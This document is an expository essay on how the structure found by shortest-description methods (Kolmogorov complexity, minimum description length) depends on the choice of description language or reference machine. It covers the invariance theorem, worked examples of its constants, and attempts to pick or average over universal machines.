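# How structure found by compression depends on the description language

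## What it means to find structure by compression

Data compression means rewriting data in fewer bits so that a decoder can still recover the original. Only data with some regularity can be compressed, so people who want to learn from data have long used compression to look for structure. They search for the shortest description, take out the model it contains, and treat that model as an account of how the data came about. But every description has to be in some language. A description language here is any fixed rule that turns descriptions into data, such as a programming language, a file compressor, a family of statistical models, or a neural network architecture. The model contained in the shortest description may differ from one language to another.

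In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald compares three sequences of 10,000 bits. The first is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, which a one-line program can print. The second came from tosses of a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the sequence can print it. The third has about four 0s for every 1. No rule determines each bit, but a code can use this inexact regularity to shorten the sequence to about 7,200 bits.

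### Code length and probability

A code gives each possible message its own string of bits, called a codeword. In one of Grünwald's examples, the letter a becomes 0, b becomes 10 and c becomes 11. No codeword is the beginning of another, so a reader can always tell where one letter ends and the next starts. Codes with this property are called prefix codes. If c became 01 instead, the codeword for a would be the beginning of the codeword for c, and 010 could mean "ab" or "ca".

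Short codewords are scarce, and *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) has a neat way of proving it. Write all the numbers between 0 and 1 in binary. The codeword 0 covers every number whose expansion begins with 0, which is half of the interval. The codeword 10 covers a quarter. In general a codeword of L bits covers a stretch of length 2^(-L), and in a prefix code no two stretches overlap, so their lengths add up to at most 1:

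sum over all x of 2^(-L(x)) ≤ 1

This is the Kraft inequality. The converse also holds. For any list of codeword lengths that satisfies the inequality, one can build a prefix code by cutting adjacent stretches from the left end of the interval, longest first, and reading a codeword off each.

Non-negative numbers that add up to at most 1 can be treated as probabilities, with any shortfall assigned to an imaginary outcome that never happens. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) gives the conversion in both directions: code lengths L(x) define probabilities 2^(-L(x)), and any distribution P gives code lengths -log2 P(x), rounded up to whole bits. For example, an outcome with probability 1/8 gets a 3-bit code. Anyone who picks a code therefore also picks a set of expectations about the outcomes, even if they don't realize it.

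A short description is evidence of structure only if the description language was chosen before the data were seen, or at least wasn't fitted to them. For any code fixed in advance, the chance of compressing a sequence of fair coin tosses by more than 20 bits is below one in a million. But after seeing the tosses, as Grünwald points out, anyone can design a code that encodes that sequence as the single bit 1.

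### Programs as descriptions

The most general description language is a programming language, in which a description of some data is any program that prints the data and then stops. Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin each arrived at this idea in the 1960s. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, formalize it using a numbered list of all possible computing machines, T1, T2, T3 and so on. A universal machine U reads a number i and then a program y, and outputs whatever T_i would output on y. U can therefore run any other machine's programs, with i acting as the interpreter.

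We fix one universal machine, U, as the reference machine. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data x, K_U(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program, prefix included, that makes U output x and halt. The halting programs of U form a prefix code, so everything above about lengths and probabilities applies to them. A different reference machine gives different values, but by the invariance theorem the two differ by at most a constant that does not depend on x.

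No program can compute K_U for every string. Suppose one could. Then a second program could take a number m, go through all strings in order, and print the first one with complexity at least m. The second program has some fixed length c, and writing down m takes roughly 2 log2 m more bits. So the string it prints has complexity at least m but at most about 2 log2 m + c, which is impossible for large m. One can still approach K_U(x) from above by running more and more programs and noting the length of the shortest that has printed x so far. This length can only fall, but there is in general no way to tell whether it has reached K_U(x).

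In practice, people replace the ideal complexity with something computable, such as the file compressor gzip or a restricted family of statistical models. Grünwald and Vitányi call the ideal complexity an intrinsic property of the object, but they write that the notion of information resulting from the computable substitutes "can make no claims to objectivity or absoluteness". On their account, even the ideal quantity is asymptotic, and saying that a particular string has complexity b means little.

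### Models inside descriptions

A shortest program is one run of bits, with no label on the part that deserves to be called a model. The two-part code supplies the label. It first states a hypothesis H and then the data D with the help of H, at a total cost of

L(H) + L(D|H)

Minimum description length (MDL) is the practice of choosing, within a given model class and code, the model that minimizes the total bits needed to describe the model and then the data with its help. (Later versions often merge these two parts into one.) Grünwald gives the example of a table of the heights from which someone dropped an object and the times it took to land. One can send the coefficients of a quadratic, then the heights, then the small deviations of the measured times from the predicted ones. A straight line would take fewer bits to state but would leave larger errors to list. A polynomial that passes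 through every point leaves no errors, but its coefficients use up the bits saved. The model with the smallest total lies somewhere between these two.

Kolmogorov complexity has the same form. Up to a constant, K(x) is the smallest value of K(i) + l(p), where T_i is a machine that outputs x when given a program p, and l(p) is the length of that program. Grünwald and Vitányi interpret the machine as the regular part of the data and the program as the accidental part. For astronomical observations, the machine would contain the law of gravity and the program would contain the measurement errors.

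Even within one language, several models may give the shortest total. Suppose a model is a finite set S of strings that contains x. The two parts are then K(S) bits to describe the set and log2 |S| bits to give the position of x within it. The set whose only member is x gives a total as short as any other, and it treats all of x as model, with no noise. Grünwald and Vitányi break the tie by choosing the simplest set that reaches the minimum.

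Kolmogorov's structure function relates the complexity allowed for a model of a string to the noise that remains. *On Kolmogorov Structure Functions* (2024) argues that this function is flat for every string that shares little information with the halting sequence (the record of which programs eventually stop), and that strings in the physical world are of this kind. A flat function gives no point at which to separate model from noise. The proposed remedy is to restrict the admissible models, as MDL does. That may well be right, but restricting the models is itself a choice of description language, so the structure found still depends on that choice.

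### One string in two languages

The 16-bit string 0001000001000000, which has 1s at positions 4 and 10, can be described in a small language with four ways of stating a model. The codeword 0 means "any string of 16 bits", 100 means "every odd position is 0", and 101 means "every even position is 0". The codeword 11, followed by a five-bit number, means "exactly this many 1s". A description states the model and then gives the string's position in a list of all the strings the model permits.

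There are 256 strings with a 0 in every odd position, so picking one out takes 8 bits. Adding the 3 bits for the model gives a description of 11 bits, and no other description of the string in this language is as short.

Those 3 bits record one general fact about the string, but not which of the 256 it is. This is why people call the model part an abstraction. In *Algorithmic Statistics*, Gács, Tromp and Vitányi describe it as a summary of the regularity, or meaningful information, in the data. *Algorithmic abstractions*, a page from a research group's wiki, proposes data compression as a starting definition of abstraction. Grünwald and Vitányi give the example of sending a photograph of rain. If the channel is narrow, the sender can transmit only that the picture shows rain and let the receiver place the drops at random. The new picture differs from the original in every drop but still serves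 much the same purpose.

Suppose someone who expects 1s to be rare designs a second language. In it, "exactly k 1s" is written as 0, then k 1s, then a closing 0, so "exactly two 1s" is 0110. The codeword 10 means "any string". The language has no word for odd or even. To require 0s at certain positions, one writes 11 and then a 16-bit mask that marks those positions.

| Model | Bits to pick out the string | Total, first language | Total, second language |
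|---|---|---|---|
| Every odd position is 0 | 8 | 3 + 8 = **11** | 18 + 8 = 26 |
| Exactly two 1s | 7 | 7 + 7 = 14 | 4 + 7 = **11** |
| Any string | 16 | 1 + 16 = 17 | 2 + 16 = 18 |

Both languages are valid prefix codes and compress the string to 11 bits, but they contain different abstractions, which lead to different forecasts. Under the first model, another string from the same source would have about four 1s, all at even positions. Under the second, it would have exactly two, with odd positions as likely as even ones.

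The string's shortest description in the first language leaves out the combination of the two models, even though both are true of the string and one might call the combination its real structure. Only 28 strings satisfy both conditions, so picking one out would take just 5 bits. But stating both conditions in that language would take 10 bits even if the word "and" took no bits, for a total of 15.

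A better reply is that 16 bits is very little data. Suppose the source produced more strings, each with four 1s, always at even positions. In the second language, "exactly four 1s" takes 6 bits once and 11 bits per string, whereas the mask takes 18 bits once and 8 bits per string. From the fifth such string on, the mask gives the shorter total description, and the same model is then shorter in both languages. So enough data can sometimes overcome a difference in language. The amount needed depends on how much the languages differ, and in this toy case they differ very little.

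### The claim, and why people want it to be true

The claim to test is that the model in the shortest description is a fact about the data, and that different learners will therefore find it. Even if the model is a fact about the data, different learners may not find it, because no general procedure finds shortest descriptions and every actual learner relies on some substitute.

Grünwald warns that a hypothesis can have a very long description under one code and a short one under another, so a careless two-part method "is in danger of becoming arbitrary". He also warns that with small samples, even the ideal method may choose a hypothesis because of accidental features of a programming language's syntax. He thinks that later forms of minimum description length (MDL) remove much of the arbitrariness. By Grünwald's account, Jorma Rissanen, MDL's main originator, regarded models as languages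 for expressing useful properties of data and did not assume a true state of nature behind them.

Research on AI gives one reason to want more than this. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis holds that the physical world allows compact summaries, in that the information about a system that is relevant far away from it has far fewer dimensions than the system itself. According to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, these summaries are the high-level concepts that humans typically use, and a wide variety of cognitive architectures will learn approximately the same ones. In the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he says that if this is right, researchers should be able to look inside neural networks and find such concepts there. He also thinks it would explain how a baby can learn the word "apple" from one or two examples, even though there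 are astronomically many ways to sort images into apples and non-apples. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* suggests that a very strong version might bring "alignment by default", the hope that AI systems would learn what humans value without special effort. None of this mentions shortest descriptions, and Wentworth's mathematics concerns information at a distance. But if compression did lead every learner to the same model, that would be another obvious reason to expect different learners to share concepts.

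### What two languages can agree on

Two description languages, or two learners that use them, can agree on the total length of the description, the predictions, or the internal structure of the model. People arguing about compression often show one of these kinds of agreement and then assume another without showing it.

The invariance theorem covers only total length. In the example above, the totals were equal to the bit but the models differed, so we can't infer the model from a match in total length. To check whether a different language could have changed the winner, one has to compare the theorem's additive constant with the margin between the competing models.

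Predictive agreement means that two learners give the same probabilities to the same observations. The probabilities must match for each observation, which is a stricter requirement than matching in one total, and we can test this on fresh data. For some purposes, predictive agreement is enough. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, note that scientists often overturn or revise their models, and argue that from a purely utilitarian point of view only the predictions matter. That seems right for someone who has to make a decision, but predictive agreement is not enough to support the claim that the parts of the model exist in the world.

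Two learners' models agree in structure when a short rule computes the parts or variables inside one from those inside the other. For example, one program for Grünwald's first sequence prints the block 0001 repeatedly and counts the copies. Another counts positions up to 10,000 and prints a 1 when the position is divisible by four and a 0 otherwise. Simple arithmetic converts the copy number and the place within the block into the position, and back again, so the two programs agree in structure as well as in predictions.

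Wentworth gives an example of a system whose behaviour does not reveal its internal structure. The system encrypts its inputs and decrypts its outputs, so everything in between looks like pure noise, yet it can still behave optimally. Its predictions could match those of an ordinary system exactly. But if the key is long and random, no short rule connects the internals of the two systems, and comparing their outputs would not reveal this. One has to look inside both systems for such a rule. Since the rule's length is measured in some description language, even this check depends partly on the choice of language.

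## Calculating how much a change of reference machine can matter

Suppose one model of some data has a description 40 bits shorter than another model's on a particular reference machine. To find out whether the second model could have the shorter description on a different machine, we need to know how much description lengths can differ between the two machines. The invariance theorem limits this difference, and its proof shows that the limit is the length of an interpreter, which we can estimate.

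### The theorem and its proof

Let U be a universal machine and V any other machine. By the invariance theorem there is a constant c, which depends on U and V but not on the data, such that for every string x

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

*Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?* (Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, 2004) proves this with a machine, U, that is simple enough to run by hand. U counts the 0s before the first 1 in its input, then passes everything after that 1 to the machine with that number on the list of all machines. On the input 0001p, for example, U does what T3 would do with the program p.

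V is somewhere on the list, say at number e. Let p be the shortest program that makes V output x, so p has K_V(x) bits. If we put e 0s and a 1 in front of p, we get a program that makes U output x and is e + 1 + K_V(x) bits long. U's shortest program for x can't be longer than this one, so the inequality holds with c = e + 1.

If V is also universal, the same argument with U and V swapped gives K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + d. So for every x, K_U(x) is at most c bits above K_V(x) and at most d bits below it. The constants c and d can be very different.

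The prefix is an interpreter for V, and it is the same for every x. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff point out that if U runs LISP programs, the constant is the length of a LISP program that interprets V's language. Müller's *Defining Algorithmic Probability or Complexity in a Machine-Independent Way is Impossible* calls the length of the shortest such prefix the emulation complexity K_U(V), and writes the theorem as K_U(x) ≤ K_U(V) + K_V(x).

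Even the way U reads machine numbers affects the constant. U counts 0s, so machine number 1,000 needs a prefix of 1,001 bits. Another universal machine might read the number in binary, with an extra 0 before each digit and a 1 to mark the end. The number 1,000 has ten binary digits, so the prefix shrinks to 21 bits.

Solomonoff published the theorem first, in 1964, with an informal proof. Kolmogorov calls it the fundamental theorem in *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information* (1968), the English translation of a 1965 paper. Sources disagree about Chaitin's date. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff credit him with an independent proof in 1966. But according to Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, his 1966 paper studied one specific kind of machine without considering optimality, and he made the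 general claim in 1969.

### Optimal machines and universal machines

Kolmogorov and Solomonoff had slightly different requirements for a reference machine U. Kolmogorov wanted U to be optimal, meaning that its complexities exceed those of any other machine by at most a constant. Solomonoff wanted U to be universal, meaning that for every machine V there is a fixed string v such that U, given v followed by any program p, does exactly what V does with p. He called v the "translation instructions".

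Two machines can produce all the same outputs and still assign complexities that differ by more than any fixed constant. For example, a machine could accept only programs in which every bit appears twice in a row, remove the duplicates, and run a universal machine U on what remains. It can produce any output that U can, but every complexity doubles. The difference between a string's complexities on the two machines therefore equals its complexity on U, so no constant bounds the difference for all strings.

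Every universal machine is optimal, by the proof above, but some optimal machines are not universal. Bauwens and colleagues construct one by taking an optimal machine and putting either 1 or 01 in front of each of its programs, whichever makes the total length even. This adds at most two bits to each program, so the new machine is still optimal, but it halts on no program of odd length. A universal machine must halt on some programs of odd length, because when it simulates a machine that halts on every input, it must halt on the prefix v followed by any string.

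Textbooks differ over which requirement to use, but Bauwens and colleagues prove that the choice doesn't change the theory of plain complexity, the version in which programs need not form a prefix code because the machine can see where its input ends. For any optimal machine D, they construct a universal machine that gives every string exactly the same complexity as D does.

The trick is to find programs that are never the shortest for any string on D. Programs that begin with d zeros meet this condition when d is large enough. Such a program can be compressed by stating d in about 2 log2 d bits and then copying out the rest, which saves roughly d − 2 log2 d bits, less a constant. So if the program printed some string y, there would be a shorter description of y, and because D is optimal, D would have a shorter program for y too.

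Bauwens and colleagues use those programs to make D universal. They redefine D so that, after d zeros, it runs a universal machine on the remaining input. All of D's old shortest programs still work, and if d is large enough, the d extra bits prevent any new program from being shorter, so no complexity changes.

They prove the same result for prefix complexity. The stricter definition therefore doesn't narrow the choice of reference machine, because for any optimal machine, however odd, some universal machine gives the same complexities.

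### How different two machines can be

Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, calls Kolmogorov complexity universal because any universal computer gives roughly the same measure. The measures from any two universal computers differ by at most a constant, but no single constant works for all pairs.

In an extreme example from Müller, changing the reference machine reduces the length of a string's shortest program from about a million bits to one. The string, s, records a million tosses of a fair coin. On an ordinary universal machine, U_nice, there is almost certainly no program for s much shorter than a million bits. A second machine, U_bad, prints s if its input is 0, and runs y on U_nice if its input is 1 followed by a program y. U_bad is also universal, because it can run any U_nice program with one extra bit.

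The theorem holds for this pair, but the two constants are very unequal. U_bad needs one bit to imitate U_nice, so a string's complexity on U_bad is at most one bit higher than on U_nice. For U_nice to imitate U_bad, the interpreter has to include s, which makes the constant about a million bits.

The same construction can reverse the order of two strings ranked by complexity. Suppose one string has complexity 100 on U and another has complexity 1,000. On a machine that prints the second string when its input is 0, and runs U on the rest of any input that starts with 1, their complexities are 101 and 1. Delahaye and Zenil (2008), in *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity*, point out that this can be done for any pair of strings. They describe the long program as "buried" inside the new machine, where it no longer counts towards the length.

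A reference machine can be designed to make a row of zeros look more complex than any other string of the same length. An ordinary machine prints a million zeros from a short program, so the new machine needs a prefix of about a million bits before it will run ordinary programs. In general, a machine that makes a simple string look complex needs a long prefix to imitate ordinary machines, and ordinary machines need a long prefix to imitate one that makes a complex string look simple. If two machines can each imitate the other with a short prefix, the complexities they assign to any string can't differ much.

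The Kraft inequality also limits how many strings can have short programs on any one machine, since at most 2^k strings can have complexity k or less. U_bad can assign low complexity to a few chosen strings, but on any universal machine most million-bit strings still have a complexity of about a million.

A change of reference machine can matter most for short strings, because an interpreter may be longer than the string itself. Kolmogorov intended his theorem for amounts of information so large that the constant is negligible, and thought it meaningless to ask how much information 0110 conveys about 1100. The constant becomes relatively less important as strings get longer, but the difference between two machines need not converge and can rise and fall anywhere within the permitted range. *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy* (2016) notes that the theorem gives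 no rate of convergence.

A small difference in bits can be a large difference in probability. Suppose we feed a machine coin tosses as its program. The probability that it outputs x is the sum of 2^(-|p|) over all programs p that print x, where |p| is the length of p. Adding the c-bit interpreter turns every program for V into a program for U and divides its probability by 2^c. So U gives x at least 2^(-c) times the probability that V gives it, and the same argument with d bounds the ratio in the other direction. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) notes that the additive constant for complexity becomes a multiplicative constant for probability. Ten bits allow a factor of about a thousand, and 300 bits allow a factor of about 10^90. For Müller's string s, changing the machine raises the probability from roughly 2^(-1,000,000) to more than one half.

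### Published sizes of the constant

Nobody would choose U_bad in good faith, so the practical question is how much sensible machines differ. Kolmogorov doubted that anyone could pick a single machine without "explicit arbitrariness". But he supposed that estimates from reasonable choices would differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, and that the complexity of *War and Peace* was therefore almost uniquely defined. Experiments in his department, in which people guessed how literary texts continue, gave upper estimates of complexity of about 0.9 to 1.4 bits per character. At that rate, a novel of some three million characters comes to a few million bits, and a difference of a few hundred bits would be about 0.01% of the total.

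In a 1977 paper that Bauwens and colleagues quote, Leonid Levin observed that complexity often appears in the exponent of important formulas, where a discrepancy of only tens of bits is tolerable. Ideally, he wrote, the choice of machine would change the complexity by only a few bits. He proposed a concrete optimal machine and expected its complexity values to differ from those of other natural choices by no more than a few hundred bits, or perhaps several tens in one version. As far as Bauwens and colleagues can tell, nobody ever used this machine.

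Their example of a formula with complexity in the exponent comes from statistics. Someone wants to argue from the result of 1,000 coin tosses that the coin wasn't fair. Every sequence has probability 2^(-1000), so a low probability alone proves nothing. The sequence counts as evidence only if it is also simple. Since there are about 2^C events of complexity C or less, they suggest multiplying the probability by 2^C to get an effective p-value. A sequence with complexity 970 then has a p-value of 2^(-30), or about one in a billion. On a machine that makes the sequence 30 bits more complex, the p-value is 1, and the sequence is no longer evidence against a fair coin. They see no practical hope of using a specific complexity function as a formal standard of proof in court.

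John Tromp has done the most to replace guesses with actual programs. In his version of combinatory logic, a very small formal language built from functions, a universal program takes only 425 bits. For the corresponding machine he also proved that

K(x, y) ≤ K(x) + K(y|x*) + 1876

where x* is a shortest program for x. The 1,876 bits pay for a program that combines two descriptions into one. They are an overhead within one language, so they don't measure the distance between two languages, though they do give an idea of what routine operations cost. Tromp, in *Binary Lambda Calculus*, gives smaller figures for another of his languages: 232 bits for the universal machine and 657 for the same inequality.

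Tromp's page also contains an interpreter for Brainfuck, a deliberately minimal programming language with eight commands. The interpreter is 829 bits long and is written in a version of his language that works in bytes. Its length bounds how much longer the shortest description of an object can be in that version than in Brainfuck. A bound in the other direction would require an interpreter for his language written in Brainfuck, which he leaves as an exercise.

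For ordinary programming languages, Bauwens and colleagues offer a rough analogy with 8-bit computers, on which an interpreter or compiler for a language like Pascal could fit into several kilobytes. That suggests constants between 10^4 and 10^5 bits, the range Kolmogorov hoped to avoid, although even 10^5 bits would be only a few percent of *War and Peace*.

Changing the machine can make a particular constant small. Bauwens and colleagues construct an optimal machine with ten-bit codewords for a chosen list of, say, a hundred operations. Applying any operation on the list then adds at most ten bits to a description. But the programs for those operations are now part of the machine, so the description length does not include them. A small constant may therefore only mean that someone designed the language for the task, and I would not take it as evidence of neutrality.

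### How much data it takes to overcome the constant

In a two-part code, changing the reference machine affects only the length of the first part, which describes the model. The length of the second part, which encodes the observations, depends on the probabilities the model assigns to them. The choice of machine therefore favors one model over another by a fixed number of bits, while the advantage of a better-fitting model grows with the number of observations.

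Take two models and two machines:

| | Length of model 1 | Length of model 2 | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A | 300 bits | 340 bits | 40 bits for model 1 |
| Machine B | 330 bits | 310 bits | 20 bits for model 2 |

Suppose model 2 uses 0.01 fewer bits per observation on average, which means that it gives a typical observation about 0.7 percent more probability. On machine A, model 2 starts with a description 40 bits longer than model 1's, so its total is shorter only after 4,000 observations. On machine B, its total is shorter from the start. With 1,000 observations, someone using A would choose model 1 and someone using B would choose model 2, and both would have followed the method correctly. With 10,000 observations, both would choose model 2, whose total is shorter by 60 bits on A and by 120 bits on B.

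The prior odds are about a trillion to one in favour of model 1 under machine A, and about a million to one in favour of model 2 under machine B.

No length in the table changes by more than 30 bits between machines, but the margin between the models changes by 60, because one model's length rises by 30 bits and the other's falls by 30. In general, if the constants in the two directions are c and d, the margin can change by up to c + d bits. A model is certain to stay ahead after the change of machine only if it leads by more than c + d bits.

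Now suppose that model 2 relies on some mathematics that machine B has built in, and that writing it out on machine A gives model 1 a head start of 10,000 bits. At the same 0.01 bit per observation, model 2 needs a million observations to draw level. The calculation is always the head start divided by the average saving:

| Head start | Saving of 0.001 bit | Saving of 0.01 bit | Saving of 0.1 bit |
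|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 40,000 | 4,000 | 400 |
| 829 bits (Tromp's Brainfuck interpreter) | 829,000 | 82,900 | 8,290 |
| 10,000 bits | 10 million | 1 million | 100,000 |
| 100,000 bits | 100 million | 10 million | 1 million |

These figures are averages, so the crossing point will vary with the particular data. If the models fit equally well, the saving is zero and there is no crossing point.

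The larger head starts are also pessimistic. An interpreter has to handle every program in a language, but comparing two models involves only two programs, which a programmer can often translate directly in far fewer bits. Anyone worried about the choice of language can therefore write both models in both languages and compare the lengths. These lengths are only upper bounds on the true complexities, but they are usually more informative than a general constant of 10,000 bits.

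### A test for statements about complexity

Many theorems about Kolmogorov complexity don't mention a reference machine. We can check whether such a statement depends on one by replacing every K(x) with K(x) + b(x), where b(x) can vary from string to string and can be positive or negative, but its absolute value never exceeds a fixed bound. If the statement remains true however large that bound is, no change of universal machine can make it false. Bauwens and colleagues call such statements O(1)-robust.

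For strings of length at most n, the complexity of a pair is at most the sum of the two separate complexities plus a term of order log n. This rule still holds after any bounded change in complexity, because the logarithmic term absorbs the change. K also remains uncomputable after a bounded change. This needs checking, because a bounded change can make some other uncomputable functions computable, but the usual proof for K rules out every computable function that stays within a bounded distance of it.

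Which infinite sequences count as random does not depend on the reference machine. A sequence is random if there is a constant c such that, for every N, its first N bits have complexity at least N − c. *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026) points out that changing the machine can change the smallest such c, but not whether one exists.

The statement that plain complexity is always an even number fails the test, since it is true on some universal machines, while on others every complexity is odd. "This string is simpler than that one" also fails, as the reversed rankings showed. But failing the test doesn't prove that a statement depends on the machine. For every n there is an n-bit string with plain complexity at least n. This is true on all machines, because there are fewer programs shorter than n bits than there are n-bit strings. It still fails the test, because subtracting a constant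 from every complexity would make it false. The weaker version, with n − c in place of n for some constant c, passes.

The statement "model 2 eventually gives the shorter total description" holds under any bounded change in the description lengths if model 2's average saving per observation stays above zero, since its lead then grows without limit. A large enough bounded change would reverse any finite lead, so the statement "model 2 gives the shortest description of these 10,000 observations" can't pass the same test. For a result like this, one can report how large a change it would survive. In the first example, model 2's 60-bit lead on machine A survives if each model's length shifts by less than 30 bits. To survive shifts of up to 10,000 bits in each length, model 2 would need a lead of more than 20,000 bits, which would take just over two million observations.

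## Choosing a reference machine and defending the choice

A paper can report how large a change of machine its result would survive, but this helps only if readers can tell which machines are serious alternatives. If every universal machine counts, someone can always build one that reverses the result. So people have looked for reasons to prefer some machines to others.

### Picking a small machine

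One option is to use a machine so small that nobody could have hidden anything in it. Levin's machine, Chaitin's version of LISP and Tromp's lambda calculus are examples. If an interpreter for the small machine takes only 500 bits in an ordinary language, then by the invariance theorem no string can be more than 500 bits simpler on the small machine. Müller's U_bad would need a far longer interpreter, because the interpreter would have to contain the machine's million random bits.

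But those 500 bits are a length in the ordinary language. Nelson Goodman showed in 1955 why this matters. Call a thing grue if someone has already observed it and it is green, or if nobody has observed it yet and it is blue. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, but "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" predict different colours for the next one. Which word is more complicated depends on the language you start with. In ordinary English, grue has the longer definition, because it mentions two colours and an observation. But Goodman also defined a second word, bleen, for things that are blue if observed and green if not. Someone who grew up with grue and bleen would have to define green as "grue if observed, bleen if not", and so would find green more complicated.

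Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, applies the riddle to universal machines. Suppose a sequence starts with ten 0s. In Python, a program that prints 0s forever takes two lines, and one that prints ten 0s and then 1s forever takes six. So someone who measures simplicity in Python will expect another 0. But on what Neth calls a "gruesome" machine, the sequence that switches to 1s is simpler, so its user will expect a 1.

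We can easily build such a machine, G, by taking an ordinary universal machine U and flipping every output bit after the tenth. Every program that prints 0s forever on U prints ten 0s and then 1s forever on G, and vice versa, so the two sequences swap complexities exactly. G is also universal. To make it imitate any machine T, we give it the prefix that makes U imitate "T with every bit after the tenth flipped", and the two flips cancel.

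Requiring a machine to have a short interpreter for its own programs, a length Tromp puts at 232 bits for his machine, doesn't rule out G. Any prefix that makes U treat the rest of its input as an ordinary U program also makes G treat the rest as an ordinary G program, so the two self-interpreters have the same length. A user of U can object that G is just U with an extra flip, but a user of G can say the same about U, since flipping G's bits again gives back U.

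The flip also takes little code. A routine that counts to ten and then inverts bits might take a few dozen bits in an ordinary language, so a rule that excludes U_bad will probably allow G. A few dozen bits are enough here because the two programs that G swaps differ in length by only about that much.

The same thing happens when people judge simplicity by the size of a model class. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give an example that uses the numbers 0 to 18, with arithmetic that wraps around at 19. An unknown function returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11, and the task is to predict what it returns for 0. Both f(x) = x and f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) fit these observations, but the first gives 0 and the second gives 9.

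The first function is one of only 361 straight lines, while there are 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less. One might prefer it for that reason, but the second function also belongs to a class of 361, the cubics that begin x³ − 4x². That class seems contrived because its leading terms came from the data. If someone had fixed the same class in advance, its size would not count against it.

### Averaging over machines

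Müller tried to average over all universal machines instead of choosing one, giving little weight to machines like U_bad. The weights would come from a random walk. Once a universal machine has read one bit of its input, we can treat it as a new machine that does with the rest of the input whatever the original would have done. So we can start at any universal machine, toss a coin for the next bit, move to the resulting machine, and repeat. (If one of the two bits leads to a machine that isn't universal, the walk takes the other.) If the walk spent a fixed share of its time at each machine in the long run, those shares, called a stationary distribution, would be the weights.

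The idea looks promising because the walk can leave U_bad easily but needs about a million particular bits to return, so it should visit U_bad very rarely.

However, the walk never settles down. Müller proves this with a series of machines M1, M2, M3 and so on, in which M_i reads i bits. If all of them are 0, it turns into an ordinary universal machine. Otherwise it turns into M_(i+1), which is almost a copy of itself. Each M_i is universal, because a row of 0s leads to a universal machine. The chance of leaving the series is 1/2 at M1, 1/4 at M2, 1/8 at M3 and so on, so the chance of never leaving it is

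1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × 15/16 × ... ≈ 0.289

A walk that starts at M1 therefore has at least a 29 percent chance of never returning to it. Since every universal machine can reach every other, it follows that the long-run share of every machine is zero. Müller compares the series to a computer virus.

The walk settles down on some smaller sets of machines, including suitable finite ones, though Müller knew of no interesting example. Even on those sets, his general bounds don't guarantee that a machine like U_bad gets a small weight. Because one bit leads from U_bad to U_nice, the bounds allow U_bad up to twice the weight of U_nice.

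His second proof uses any computable rule that permutes strings to rename the outputs of every machine, as we did to get G from U. If a certain bit takes the walk from machine C to machine D, the same bit takes it from the renamed C to the renamed D, so the walk on the renamed machines is an exact copy of the original.

If the walk settles on a set that contains, for every machine, another machine that outputs the same strings with all bits inverted, then 10111 and 01000 get the same probability. The averaging has then removed a preference that was only a quirk of individual machines. But the set of all universal machines contains every renamed version of its members. Each string would then need the same probability as infinitely many other strings, which is possible only if they all have probability zero. If we instead choose a smaller set on which the walk does settle, renaming its machines'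 outputs generally gives a different set on which the walk settles equally well, so the walk gives us no basis for choosing between them.

In Müller's physical example, measuring the complexity of a gas's state first requires writing the state as a string of bits, for example with the positions before the velocities or after them. Changing the format is a renaming, so people who accepted the same reference machine could still disagree about how to write down the data.

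He concludes from this that every attempt to get rid of the additive constant must fail, but he argues for this wider claim without proving it. I think the argument is conclusive against rules that rank machines only by which prefixes make them imitate which others. Such a rule can't separate U from G, because renaming doesn't change those facts.

A rule for choosing the machine could avoid this problem by using facts that renaming does change, such as how many parts a physical device needs. For example, G needs an extra counter when built in the obvious way. Müller replies that people can read a machine's output in different ways, so the choice of encoding returns when we decide what counts as the device's output. This reply is strong, but it doesn't show that physics could never give a reason to prefer one reading. Anyone who relies on such a rule would need to defend it as a claim about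 physics.

The argument also doesn't show that the remaining ambiguity has to be large. U and G differ by perhaps a few dozen bits, while U_nice and U_bad differ by a million. A method that left only the short renamings would be very useful, but deciding which renamings are short raises the problem with small machines again.

### Counting what small machines produce

Delahaye and Zenil took a more experimental approach. If a string is simple, many small machines should produce it, so one can run many small machines and count how often each string appears. They hoped that different kinds of machine would rank the strings similarly, and that this agreement would show which machines are natural.

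They compared two kinds of machine, the 4,096 Turing machines with two states and two symbols and the 256 simplest cellular automata. A Turing machine moves along a tape and changes one cell at a time according to a table of rules. In these automata, every cell in a row changes at once, depending on its own value and those of its two neighbours. They ran both kinds from completely or nearly uniform rows, once with a background of 0s and once with 1s, for ten steps per bit of the strings they wanted to compare.

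Before comparing the rankings, they grouped each string with its mirror image and its inverse, assuming that these should have the same complexity. These symmetries determine the number of possible groups. The correlation below is Spearman's, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

| String length | Groups ranked | Groups possible | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
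| 4 | 6 | 6 | 0.94 |
| 6 | 15 | 20 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 12 | 72 | 0.67 |
| 12 | 11 | 1,056 | 0.80 |

The correlation falls to 0.44 at length 6 and then recovers, though the recovery is less impressive than it looks because the ranking at length 12 covers only about 1 percent of the possible groups. Delahaye and Zenil accept that random-looking strings will keep changing places at the bottom of the rankings, and conjecture that the two kinds of machine approach the same limit. They would then call a machine natural if it preserves the order of strings in that limit. Soler-Toscano and colleagues (2014), in *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines*, extended the counting to the about 27 trillion machines with five states, using symmetries to reduce the number they had to run.

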